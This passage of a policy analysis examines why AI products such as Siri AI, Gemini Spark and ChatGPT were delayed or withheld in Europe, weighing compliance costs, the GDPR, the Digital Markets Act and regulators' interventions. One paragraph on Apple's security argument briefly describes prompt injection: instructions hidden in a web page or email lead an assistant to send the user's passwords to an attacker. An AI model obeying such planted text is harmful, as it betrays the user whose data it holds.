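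DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry trade association, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, about five times Mueller's annual total after the correction for high-risk systems. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports the estimate and calls for later deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE's figure for EU cybersecurity rules is far larger, at €60.2 billion a year.

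*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gives the disputed figures of €400,000 and 17 per cent as upper estimates, and argues that such costs tempt companies to evade as much of the Act as they can while obeying its letter.

These estimates mainly cover high-risk systems, such as hiring software, whereas the best-known withheld products are general assistants and the models behind them. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant to those. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated what developers would pay to comply with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It sorted models by the number of computing operations used to train them.

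| Model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61m | about €0.8m | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 | €457m | about €1.0m | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993m | about €1.4m | 0.07% |

For the smallest of these models, The Future Society assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal tests, at a cost of €362,500. Outside evaluators would cost about €101,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. The testing costs rise with model size, but much more slowly than the cost of building the model.

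These are rough calculations by an organisation with a position to defend. They were made before any technical standards existed, for a draft that lawmakers later changed. But even if the true cost for GPT-4 were ten times higher, it would be about 2 per cent of the investment. It is hard to see why a developer would give up the European market to save so little.

The estimate leaves out other reasons a developer might delay. It may have to discard useful training data or remove a feature that customers would pay for. It also risks a fine, which could reach €300 million for a company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion that breaches the rules on general-purpose models. Each percentage point of probability that the company will pay that maximum adds €3 million to its expected costs, more than twice the highest compliance cost in the table.

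That risk was very low until August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Enforcement raises *p* without changing *C*, so companies could begin to delay models because of the AI Act even though its rules for those models cost no more to follow than they did a year earlier. If the Commission publishes clear guidance and its first decisions are predictable, *p* may fall again.

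Interviews with companies suggest that uncertainty matters as well as expense. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, with support from the German AI Association. Participants described high compliance costs, an "atmosphere of uncertainty and fear" and a lack of official guidance. The themes included companies avoiding high-risk products and "calculated non-compliance", which the model predicts when *v* is large and *p* is small. Hacker and colleagues chose participants for their range of views, so the interviews can't show how common these responses are.

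The cost of complying with the Digital Markets Act is harder to estimate. A count of staff hours, like The Future Society's, would include the engineering a gatekeeper has to do but not the advantage it loses to rivals. A gatekeeper's own estimate would probably include both, so it matters who produced or paid for any figure.

Outsiders also have trouble estimating *v*. Apple's published accounts combine Europe with India, the Middle East and Africa, and no company reports the monthly profit from a single AI feature in the EU. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether compliance was too expensive for a particular launch, even if they have a reliable estimate of *C*.

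### Apps that disappeared when the GDPR took effect

Economists have studied products leaving a market in much more detail for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, near the middle of that period.

About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until late 2017, and about 600,000 left in the quarter after the law took effect. The number available fell by about a third within a year, from a peak of 2.8 million. The number of new apps entering the store also fell by 47.2 per cent after the law.

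Together, the apps that left accounted for about 3.3 per cent of usage, which suggests that their developers had little to lose. A hobbyist whose app earns €300 a year will withdraw it if compliance takes €500 of work, a cost that a large publisher would barely notice. In the launch model, these exits are evidence of a very small *v* and are compatible with a small *C*.

Janßen and colleagues thought that the apps nobody launched were the greater loss, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as entry overall. The researchers used a model of how readily people substitute one app for another to estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by 32 per cent. That estimate excludes the value of any added privacy that people would not have paid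 for themselves. About 44 per cent of newer apps requested at least one privacy-sensitive permission, compared with roughly 50 per cent before the law, though the share was already falling.

It is less clear that the GDPR caused the exits. The researchers had no control group, because apps outside Europe disappeared too. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers left the store, as did 37.7 to 50 per cent of those from developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The researchers concluded that the GDPR had affected developers nearly everywhere, but another worldwide cause would have produced the same numbers.

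Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that Google's own clear-out explained the loss of apps attributed to the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced newer technical requirements for apps and began removing old and low-quality ones. More than 116,000 apps vanished in one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had already been removing outdated apps regularly, and the number in its store stayed level as the law took effect. The critics also noted that Europe brought in less than 18 per cent of Google Play's revenue in 2018 and less than 11 per cent of the App Store's, so it would be surprising if a European law had led so many developers to give up worldwide.

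Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits, but they did not account for this clean-up. They also found that 29.7 per cent of apps requesting sensitive permissions left within a quarter of the law taking effect, against 15.6 per cent of other apps. The GDPR could explain that difference, but Google was also removing apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy.

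Their evidence on new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up did not affect. Their survey of 650 German app developers also suggests that the GDPR played a part. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had withdrawn several small apps to minimise risk while the law was unclear. The GDPR probably drove out some apps and discouraged others, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole one-third fall to it.

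### Medicines that arrive late where prices are low

Research on medicines gives a better idea of how companies choose where to launch, because many countries regulate the price of the same drug differently. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2005) tracked when 85 new drugs, first sold between 1994 and 1998, reached each of 25 countries. One of the researchers worked in public policy at the drug company AstraZeneca.

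Only 55 per cent of the possible launches took place during the study. The United States got 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and the UK 64, and none of these countries required companies to get a price approved before launch. Portugal got 26 and Japan 13. The drugs that reached Japan arrived, on average, almost two years after their first launch anywhere.

The researchers estimated each drug's likely price and sales volume in a country from those of similar drugs already sold there. They measured how expected price and volume affected the launch hazard, the chance that a drug not yet on sale in a country would launch there in the next month. A 10 per cent higher expected price raised the hazard by 2.7 per cent, and a 10 per cent higher expected volume raised it by 1.0 per cent. Companies therefore tended to launch sooner where waiting would cost them more, as the launch model predicts.

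A low price could still be profitable, because producing one more pill usually costs little. Danzon and colleagues attribute the delays to the effect that a low price in one country has on prices in others. Some governments set their own prices by looking at what other countries pay, and within the EU traders can buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive. A company that accepts a low price in France may therefore earn less in Italy and the UK. It may do better to keep negotiating and lose French sales in the meantime.

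To rule out slow safety approval as the cause, the researchers looked separately at 29 drugs that the EU had authorised for every member state at once. Sweden got 23 of them and Portugal five. Since both countries were covered by the same authorisation, the difference must have arisen afterwards. The researchers attributed it to negotiations over price and reimbursement.

Other studies support this explanation. The draft paper *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* (Kyle, 2003) covered 1,604 drugs in 28 countries between 1980 and 2000. Its estimates imply that price controls reduced the odds of a launch in any given year by about 17 to 28 per cent, depending on the statistical model. Drugs already on sale in a price-controlled country, such as France or Italy, were also less likely to launch elsewhere. In the published version, Kyle (2007) found that drugs reached low-price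 European countries even later once resale across borders became legal. *Patents, Price Controls and Access to New Drugs* (Lanjouw, 2005) covered 68 countries, including poor ones, and found that price controls tended to discourage rapid launches there too.

These studies can't establish the size of the effect precisely. Kyle recorded only whether a country had price controls, not how strict they were. Only four countries introduced controls during the period, so most of the comparison is between countries that may also differ in other ways, such as how they regulate safety or support local companies.

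### What carries over to AI

The medicines research suggests that a company may withhold a product from Europe because releasing it there could lead to losses elsewhere. Many governments copy EU laws, although none formally sets its AI rules by averaging those of other countries. If a developer gives European users control over their data, other governments may ask for the same. The developer would count the possible loss from those requests as part of *S*, and might delay a product even if its European version would be cheap to build and profitable to sell.

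One country's policies can also affect when people in another get a product. *Effects of Regulation on Drug Launch and Pricing in Interdependent Markets* finds that when high-price countries base their drug prices on those in low-price countries, companies delay launching in the low-price countries, and people there can lose out. Similarly, if a government outside Europe announces that it will demand whatever the EU obtains, it gives companies more to lose from making concessions to the EU and may prolong Europe's wait.

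The size of the drug effects does not carry over to AI. A drug company needs approval before it can sell anything, and often has to negotiate with a government that will also pay for the drug. An AI developer can usually launch without permission and set its own price, so it has less need to settle with officials first. A delay uses up part of a drug's patent term, but the drug may still sell for many years afterwards. An AI model may have only months before a better one replaces it, so its developer is more likely to skip a market altogether or wait for the next version.

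The app study is most relevant to small developers who build products on other companies' models. Many of them probably earn so little in Europe that a modest compliance cost, or one alarming letter from a lawyer, would make them leave. GovAI's count of launches by four large companies would miss them. Anyone trying to count them would face the problem Janßen and colleagues had. If app stores tighten their own AI policies when a new law takes effect, it will be hard to tell whether the law or the policies drove the developers out.

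Nobody can yet estimate from AI launches how much rising compliance costs lengthen a delay. The drug researchers could compare dozens of countries with different policies, whereas GovAI compared the United States with two markets whose data protection laws are nearly the same. The drug researchers' comparison of drugs that were legal across the whole EU suggests a simple check. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the same in every member state and the Commission enforces them centrally, so they can't be the reason a company launches a model in Germany but not in Portugal.

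## How to tell a legal obstacle from a company's choice

The comparison between Germany and Portugal suggests a general way to test a company's claim that a particular law kept its product out. The test is to compare two places, or two devices, that are as similar as possible except that the law applies to only one of them. If the company offers the product only where the law does not apply, the law probably influenced the decision. If the product is missing from both, the law can't be the whole explanation. If it is available in both, the law was not enough to keep it out.

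Comparing Apple's devices is a better way to tell whether a law is the obstacle than comparing countries, which also differ in language, size and how strictly officials enforce the rules. The DMA's interoperability duty covers only operating systems that the European Commission has designated, and the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists the iPhone's and iPad's but not the Mac's. Someone in Vienna who owns an iPhone and a Mac has the same rights under the GDPR and the AI Act on both devices, but the interoperability duty applies only to the iPhone.

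If a product is missing exactly where a law applies, that can show the law affected the company's decision, but only other evidence can show whether the company had a workable way to launch. A company that could easily comply with the DMA but wanted to discredit it would also leave its product off exactly the devices the DMA covers.

### Apple Intelligence and AirPods translation

In June 2024 Apple said that because of the DMA it did not expect to bring Apple Intelligence to EU customers that year. Apple Intelligence was its first large set of generative AI features, including writing tools and an image generator. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024), the exclusion would apply to Macs as well as iPhones and iPads. That was odd, since the DMA's duty did not cover Macs. By the time Apple Intelligence launched in the United States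 in late October, Apple had narrowed the exclusion, and Europeans could use the features in American English on a Mac but not on an iPhone.

European iPhones got Apple Intelligence in April 2025, about five months after American ones (Aymeric 2026, *Siri AI*). The update that brought it, iOS 18.4, was also the first to add languages other than English (9to5Mac, *PSA*). Language may explain part of the delay, since Apple had little reason to hurry the features to France before they worked in French. But it does not explain why iPhone owners in Ireland also waited, or why a Mac in Paris could run the features in English when an iPhone there could not.

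The text of the DMA stayed the same throughout, so Apple must have found a way to comply, grown more confident about how the Commission would read the law, or decided that the remaining risk was worth taking. Its original worry may have been sincere, but it was not a permanent obstacle.

The same update left out iPhone Mirroring. The feature is used on a Mac, which the DMA doesn't cover, but it needs an iPhone, which the DMA does cover. According to Thurrott's *Apple Explains Why Mac Users in the EU Can't Use iPhone Mirroring* (2025), Apple said in June 2025 that it feared the EU might force it to change the feature, so it was acting on a guess about what regulators would ask for.

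In September 2025 Apple withheld live translation through AirPods from some users in the EU. Thurrott's *Live Translation with Apple's AirPods Won't Be Available in the EU* reported that the block applied only to people who were in the EU and also had an Apple account registered there, and suggested that either the GDPR or the DMA might be the reason. An American tourist in Paris could therefore still use the feature to translate what Parisians said, although a worry about recording bystanders would have applied equally to tourists and residents. Apple soon named the DMA as the reason. It brought the feature to the EU in December 2025, about three months after the launch elsewhere, and said that the law had required extra engineering.

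### Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant that can hold a long conversation, draw on a user's messages and files, and carry out tasks inside other apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) said that Europeans would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple Watches were also excluded because they need a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Phone owners would keep the existing Siri (Brussels Signal, 2026). Apple gave no release date, and *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this with the earlier delay.

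A small calculation shows how much this pattern rules out. Write 1 where Siri AI is available and 0 where it is not, then compare the gap between iPhones and Macs in the EU with the same gap in the United States:

(EU iPhone − EU Mac) − (US iPhone − US Mac) = (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1

Subtracting the European Mac removes anything that affects all of Apple's European customers alike, such as the GDPR or the AI Act. Subtracting the American gap removes anything that makes Siri AI harder to offer on phones everywhere, such as the computing power that so many users would need. If either of those alone explained the absence, the result would be zero. A result of −1 means that the cause is particular to iPhones in the EU. (Siri AI is also missing from iPhones in China, where iClarified reported that Apple had more work to do.)

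The exclusion's geographic scope supports the same conclusion. Apple's statement defines the EU as the 27 member states, so the exclusion doesn't extend to Norway or Iceland, where the GDPR also applies.

Language is a weaker explanation for withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU than it was for withholding Apple's AI features in 2024. Siri AI launched in English, so language should not have kept it from iPhone owners in Dublin. Apple planned to add French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Early that month, Aymeric found the assistant already answering in French on Macs in Europe, while it remained locked on iPhones there. Germans had to wait longer for their own language. MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Siri AI isn't finished and that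 Apple blamed the EU to hide this. But the software was equally unfinished in the countries where Apple released it for phones.

Macs are also more open than iPhones, as Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out. Mac owners can already let a rival's program read their files and control other apps, so Siri AI has less of an advantage there. Apple might have been able to launch on Macs with little extra work even if the DMA had covered them. The Mac release is therefore good evidence that the duty to open up the iPhone mattered, but it doesn't show how hard that duty would have been to meet.

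### What Article 6(7) requires

The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA covers both hardware and software features, and requires gatekeepers to give rivals effective access free of charge. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and book a taxi in another company's app, a rival assistant must be able to do the same, provided the user agrees. The gatekeeper may restrict access to protect the system's integrity, but only with "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures, which it must justify.

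Apple says it cannot ship Siri AI because of the DMA. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU" (Newsday, 2026). The two statements are largely compatible, because the DMA lets Apple launch Siri AI whenever it likes, but only if rivals get equivalent access.

Apple can meet that condition by opening the iPhone to rivals first, by keeping Siri AI off the iPhone, as it has done, or by releasing a version that uses only the access rivals already have. MobiFlip argues for the third option and says Google does something similar with its Gemini assistant. A Siri app that answered questions and stored past conversations would probably need little special access, yet Apple withheld even that. A cut-down assistant might have disappointed customers, but that would be a commercial reason for withholding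 it.

When the duty is unclear, the Commission can open specification proceedings and has six months to decide what a gatekeeper must do. The decision is binding but carries no fine, because the Commission isn't ruling on whether the company has broken the law. A gatekeeper can also ask the Commission to assess measures it plans to take, though the Commission may decline.

Apple has been through such proceedings before, starting in September 2024. They led to two decisions, one on nine features that connect iPhones to headphones, watches and other devices, and one on how Apple handles requests for access. Neither settled what another company's AI assistant should be able to do on an iPhone. When Apple and the Commission were arguing about the duty in June 2026, its general wording was clear, but nobody had publicly worked out how it applied to assistants.

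### The two sides' arguments about security

Apple's main objection is that equal access would be dangerous. It says the Commission wants any AI system to be able to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing "visibility and control". Researchers have shown that attackers can hijack such systems, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or email, which an assistant reads and treats as the user's own. If the assistant can also send messages, it may forward the user's passwords to the attacker.

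To reduce this risk, Apple designed what it calls a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants would use the phone's features. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Apple had given regulators its plans and a technical proposal six months before the announcement, according to a Reuters report quoted on Michael Tsai's blog (2026). Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said the Commission was asking Apple to run "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of people.

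The Commission describes the same plan as a request for an exemption from the law. Regnier said that Apple had simply asked for one lasting at least 18 months, and that this was "not an option", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The Commission also says that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in the new market for AI assistants.

Apple is right about hijacking, but Siri AI faces the same risk because it also reads web pages and emails, and Apple offers it to iPhone owners in most of the world. The risk justifies unequal access only if rival assistants are more dangerous than Siri. They may be, because Apple processes Siri requests on the phone or on its own protected servers, whereas a rival might send the data anywhere, and Apple can't fix a flaw in another company's model. Some of these differences would justify safeguards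 that the DMA already permits, such as security checks on each assistant or a confirmation before every payment, but they are a weaker reason to deny rivals all access.

The Commission's answer also has gaps. The Commission says access would depend on the user's consent, but not whether users would approve each action or tap "allow" once, which would give them much less control. It doesn't say what safeguards would be enough either. Its statement that Apple made no concrete proposal beyond the exemption is hard to reconcile with Apple's account of the Trusted System Agent. The technology news site techyes (2026) quotes a remark comparing Apple's security to a Jenga tower that depends on the company's complete control and could collapse once others are let in. If that is accurate, Apple is partly responsible for the danger, but users would still face it.

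Much of the dispute is about timing, which security concerns do little to settle. A comment on Michael Tsai's blog points out that the Commission had refused to let Apple launch *without* the intermediary, so it is strange to accuse the Commission of demanding a reckless launch. Apple could have finished the intermediary and then released Siri AI and rival access together. Under Apple's plan, rivals would have waited up to 18 months for equal access, giving Apple a long head start while people are still choosing which assistant to rely on. Under the Commission's reading, Apple's European customers have to wait instead.

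Apple's timetable is also the best evidence that compliance was feasible, because a company that offers to open its system in 18 months presumably believes that its engineers can do it. This inference would fail if the Commission had rejected the design of the intermediary as well as the schedule. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's proposal would have limited the data that assistants could reach. If the limits applied only to rival assistants, those assistants might not have had equal access even after 18 months. Apple says that they would have had the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate without seeing the technical proposal.

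Apple's motive is unclear from what its engineers did next. Pixel Envy relays a report that none of them were working on opening Siri AI to rivals, and Joswiak told reporters that Apple had no solution "that we can engineer for", according to techyes. William Gallagher, quoted by Michael Tsai's blog, noted that Apple had previously spoken of spending hundreds of thousands of engineering hours on changes for the EU. Apple may have stopped because it saw no point in building something the regulator had rejected, or because it hoped the rule would change.

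### From the June talks to December

On 30 June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology. The talks were described as "constructive" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*), but Siri AI remained unavailable on European iPhones. By mid-August the Commission had published its version of the dispute on its website (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI for the EU.

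In a newsletter on 4 October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that nothing would change before 2027 and that the wait could be much longer. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) gives a delay of about five months as the best case. Aymeric gets a similar date by assuming Siri AI will take as long as Apple Intelligence did, which is a guess from one precedent. Gurman also thought Apple had expected frustrated customers to turn against the regulator, and that they had not yet done so.

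That would be an attempt to use platform power, and Apple's behaviour in June is some evidence of this. Techyes reports that Apple, unusually, used part of the keynote at its annual developers' conference to explain why Europeans would not get Siri AI. But Apple had by then been discussing the product privately with regulators for months, which a company that wanted to launch would also do. It may have turned to its customers only after those discussions failed.

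Apple softened its tone in October, saying that it was "working constructively with the EU" on a path forward. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, contrasted this phrase with Apple's language in June. The statement appeared in the small print for HomeView, a $299 home hub that Apple did not offer in the EU because Siri AI was missing from iPhones there, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). Apple was now giving up sales of a whole device, in addition to whatever extra sales the assistant would have brought. However, HomeView went on sale in only eight countries, so some Europeans might have had to wait for it anyway.

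MobiFlip reported on 2 November that a journalist at an Apple event had heard that the outlook was better than the small print suggested. MobiFlip attributed this to a settlement between Apple and the EU over alternative app stores, and guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027. The report is second-hand, and MobiFlip named no official. Apple announced no launch for European iPhones up to mid-November, and at the start of December it still had not given a date.

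Whether rivals get equal access on the day Siri AI arrives should be better evidence than these reports. If they do, and it arrives in spring 2027, Apple could evidently comply in less time than it asked for. If they get access later, the Commission will have conceded something close to what it refused in June.

### Google under the same duty

Google is a useful comparison because Article 6(7) also applies to its Android operating system, which the Commission has designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings on the Android features that Google's AI services, such as its assistant Gemini, use. In April it sent Google its preliminary findings and consulted the public on draft measures that would let rival assistants work with the apps on a user's phone, for instance to send an email through their usual email app, order food or share a photo. Separate proceedings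 covered Google's duty to share search data with competitors, including whether AI chatbots should qualify to receive the data.

Google kept Gemini on European phones while regulators were still deciding how much access its rivals should have, so a gatekeeper can offer an AI assistant in the EU before that decision is made. Apple might have done the same, but it would have risked a fine if it guessed wrong about what regulators would require.

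But the two companies started from different positions. Gemini already had European users who would have been annoyed if Google withdrew it, while Apple only had to hold back a launch. Android has also long let phone makers and users replace more of its parts than the iPhone does, so opening it further probably takes less redesign. According to MacRumors (2026), an EU official told the Financial Times that Google's changes to Android had prompted the Commission to consult formally on how Google could comply and avoid heavy fines. The official contrasted this with Apple's plan, which the Commission had refused because it might entrench Apple's position. Google's formal process came with a deadline, while Apple's talks over Siri AI have had no public one.

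Google has also held back the product that most resembles the new Siri. Gemini Spark is an agent that, with permission, uses the Chrome browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to arrange viewings or begin booking a flight. A person has to approve any payment. In July 2026 Google extended Spark to more than 160 countries, but not to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Europeans pay for the same subscription plans without getting Spark. Constantin adds that by September Google was weeks away from having to let rival assistants on Android match Spark.

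### Agents withheld beyond the EU

The DMA can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in London, Zurich or Lagos. The last date suggests it may be part of it, since Google would face the same objection that Apple did if it released Spark on European phones before rivals had equal access. Google has given no explanation.

OpenAI's dots were available in almost the same places until they launched in Europe on 2 December. OpenAI has no phone operating system to open up, so Article 6(7) can't have caused the delay in Europe.

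| Product | EU | Norway | UK and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI on iPhones | Withheld | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Gemini Spark | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Dots, until 2 December 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Siri AI is missing where the DMA applies, but Spark and dots were missing across a wider area in which every country has the GDPR or a data protection law much like it. Data protection law is the most plausible legal explanation for their absence. An agent that reads someone's email and logs into their accounts handles a great deal of personal data, including data about people who never agreed to use it. GovAI's researchers also found that data protection law was the main legal barrier to releasing AI models in Europe.

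Data protection law doesn't fully explain Spark's absences either. Nigeria's 2023 data protection act draws on the GDPR, but so does Brazil's law, and Brazil is not among the markets that Constantin lists as missing from Spark's expansion. Siri AI also reads personal messages, and Apple did not exclude Norway or the UK. Apple may be more confident about privacy because it processes so much on the phone, or it may be willing to take more risk. The UK also has a competition law for large platforms, and its regulator designated both Apple's and Google's mobile systems under that law in October 2025. Apple did not withhold Siri AI from British phones as a result, so the law is a poor explanation for Google's decision.

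Some of the pattern may not be due to any particular statute. Google may be following an administrative boundary, as OpenAI may have done with dots, and waiting until it has finished the legal and support work for the whole region. If Google releases Spark in Britain and Switzerland but still withholds it from the EEA, the DMA will become a much more likely cause. A launch in all three on the same day, as rivals gain access to Android, would be harder to interpret, because the DMA might have led Google to delay the British and Swiss launches too, even though it doesn't apply in either country.

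## What companies changed in order to enter or return to a market

If Google does bring Gemini Spark to Europe, a comparison of the European and American versions will be better evidence of regulators' leverage than Google's reasons for waiting. Regulators have already blocked or questioned several other AI products, and most of the companies launched or returned within a year, with changes that outsiders can identify.

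### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

The best-documented case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, issued the order that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there. The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set out its terms in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). To get back into Italy, OpenAI had until 30 April to do seven things:

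- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
- give people in Italy, users or not, a way to object to that use;
- let them have false statements about themselves corrected, or the data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show new users the privacy notice before they signed up, and existing users when they returned;
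- stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

The Garante also required OpenAI to run an information campaign by 15 May on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content the two had agreed on. OpenAI had to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

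ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Italians saw a "welcome back" box that asked them to confirm that they were over 18, or were between 13 and 18 and had a parent's consent, according to The Next Web (2023). The Garante had asked for more, saying in its press release *ChatGPT* (2023) that users would have to declare that they were adults, but it lifted the block anyway.

The order required several of these tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could decide how widely to offer them elsewhere. It showed the welcome box only in Italy. It applied many of the other changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to users outside Europe.

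Three days before returning to Italy, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a switch that turned off their chat history and kept those conversations out of training. This was roughly what the Garante's sixth demand required for Italians. OpenAI didn't mention Italy in its announcement. It described the switch as an easier version of an existing opt-out and promised a subscription for businesses whose data it would not train on by default. Companies worried about confidential data were asking for much the same thing as the Garante, so the switch may not be even a small example of the Brussels effect, and the order may have affected only its timing.

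None of the seven conditions required a different model. OpenAI had 19 days to comply, which was enough time to build forms but far too little to retrain a large language model. To change its legal basis for training, OpenAI had to rewrite a notice and document an assessment, but it could go on training as before. The demand for corrections came closest to requiring a change to the model, but the Garante allowed that they might not be technically possible.

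OpenAI was less cooperative about the information campaign, which was due after ChatGPT's return. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) describes a plan for notices online and in two newspapers. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it and that the campaign was too short to reach the public. It also found OpenAI's later proposals inadequate. OpenAI did sign a contract for age verification with Yoti, a specialist company, on 29 September 2023, a day before the deadline. Users could prove their age with an identity document, a credit card, or a selfie from which software estimated their age.

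### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante kept investigating after it lifted the block. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training before it launched ChatGPT, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Italian authority.

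At OpenAI's request, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) explains that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers to one lead authority for its cross-border activities. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court replied that this would require examining the violations just to determine who could judge them, and held that unfinished cases should have gone to the DPC.

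The fine therefore came too late to explain any of the changes, and OpenAI never had to pay it. The Garante needed only a few pages of reasoning to impose the block, which brought results within a month. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the fine was the only final decision any European authority had issued about ChatGPT's launch period, and argues that regulators achieved much more through pressure than through penalties.

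The Forum, however, overstates its case in saying that OpenAI would not have voluntarily set up a European presence, appointed a data protection officer or published a separate European privacy policy. According to PPC Land's timeline, OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order. OpenAI also had its own reason to want an Irish establishment, because it is easier to deal with one authority than with thirty.

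### Questions before launch: Google Bard

Google released Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in the US and UK in March 2023. In May it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to launch Bard in the EU in June. Silicon Republic reported that the DPC had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's data and how the company will reduce them. The DPC sent Google a list of questions, and Google postponed the launch.

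Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month later than planned. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Google added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and an option to keep human reviewers from reading conversations. Google also promised the DPC a report after three months. Neither Google nor the DPC said how many of these changes were for Europeans only. The July launch also added spoken responses, image analysis and support for more than 40 languages, so Google may also have needed the time to finish other work.

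In Britain, by comparison, Bard was already available when the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote to Google on 15 June 2023 asking for any impact assessments of Bard and of PaLM 2, the model behind it. The letter, ICO (2023), deals with much the same issues that concerned the DPC. British users kept their access while Google answered, so regulators can scrutinise a chatbot without keeping it off the market. However, the ICO, unlike the DPC, could not make answering its questions a practical condition of launch.

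### Meta's use of public posts in the EU and Brazil

Meta's dispute with the DPC, over training data, lasted much longer. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults in the EU and the rest of the EEA. In June the DPC, on behalf of Europe's data protection authorities, asked for a delay. Meta paused the training and held back its assistant, Meta AI, which it said would be "a second-rate experience" without local information (Baker 2024, *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*).

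Meta felt unfairly treated. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) wrote for the company that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data and that Meta was being more open about it. The complaint has some merit, because Meta gave notice of its plan and regulators stopped it, whereas OpenAI had finished training before any regulator asked questions. If regulators mainly stop the companies that consult them first, other companies will learn not to consult them.

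Nine months after the pause, Meta launched the assistant without the data it had said it needed. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a chat function in six languages across 41 European countries. According to The Decoder, Meta had not trained the model on EU users' data, and Europeans could not use the assistant to make or edit images or to ask questions about a picture. Meta therefore never strictly needed local data to launch. It may have decided that a second-rate assistant was better than none while Europeans got used to ChatGPT.

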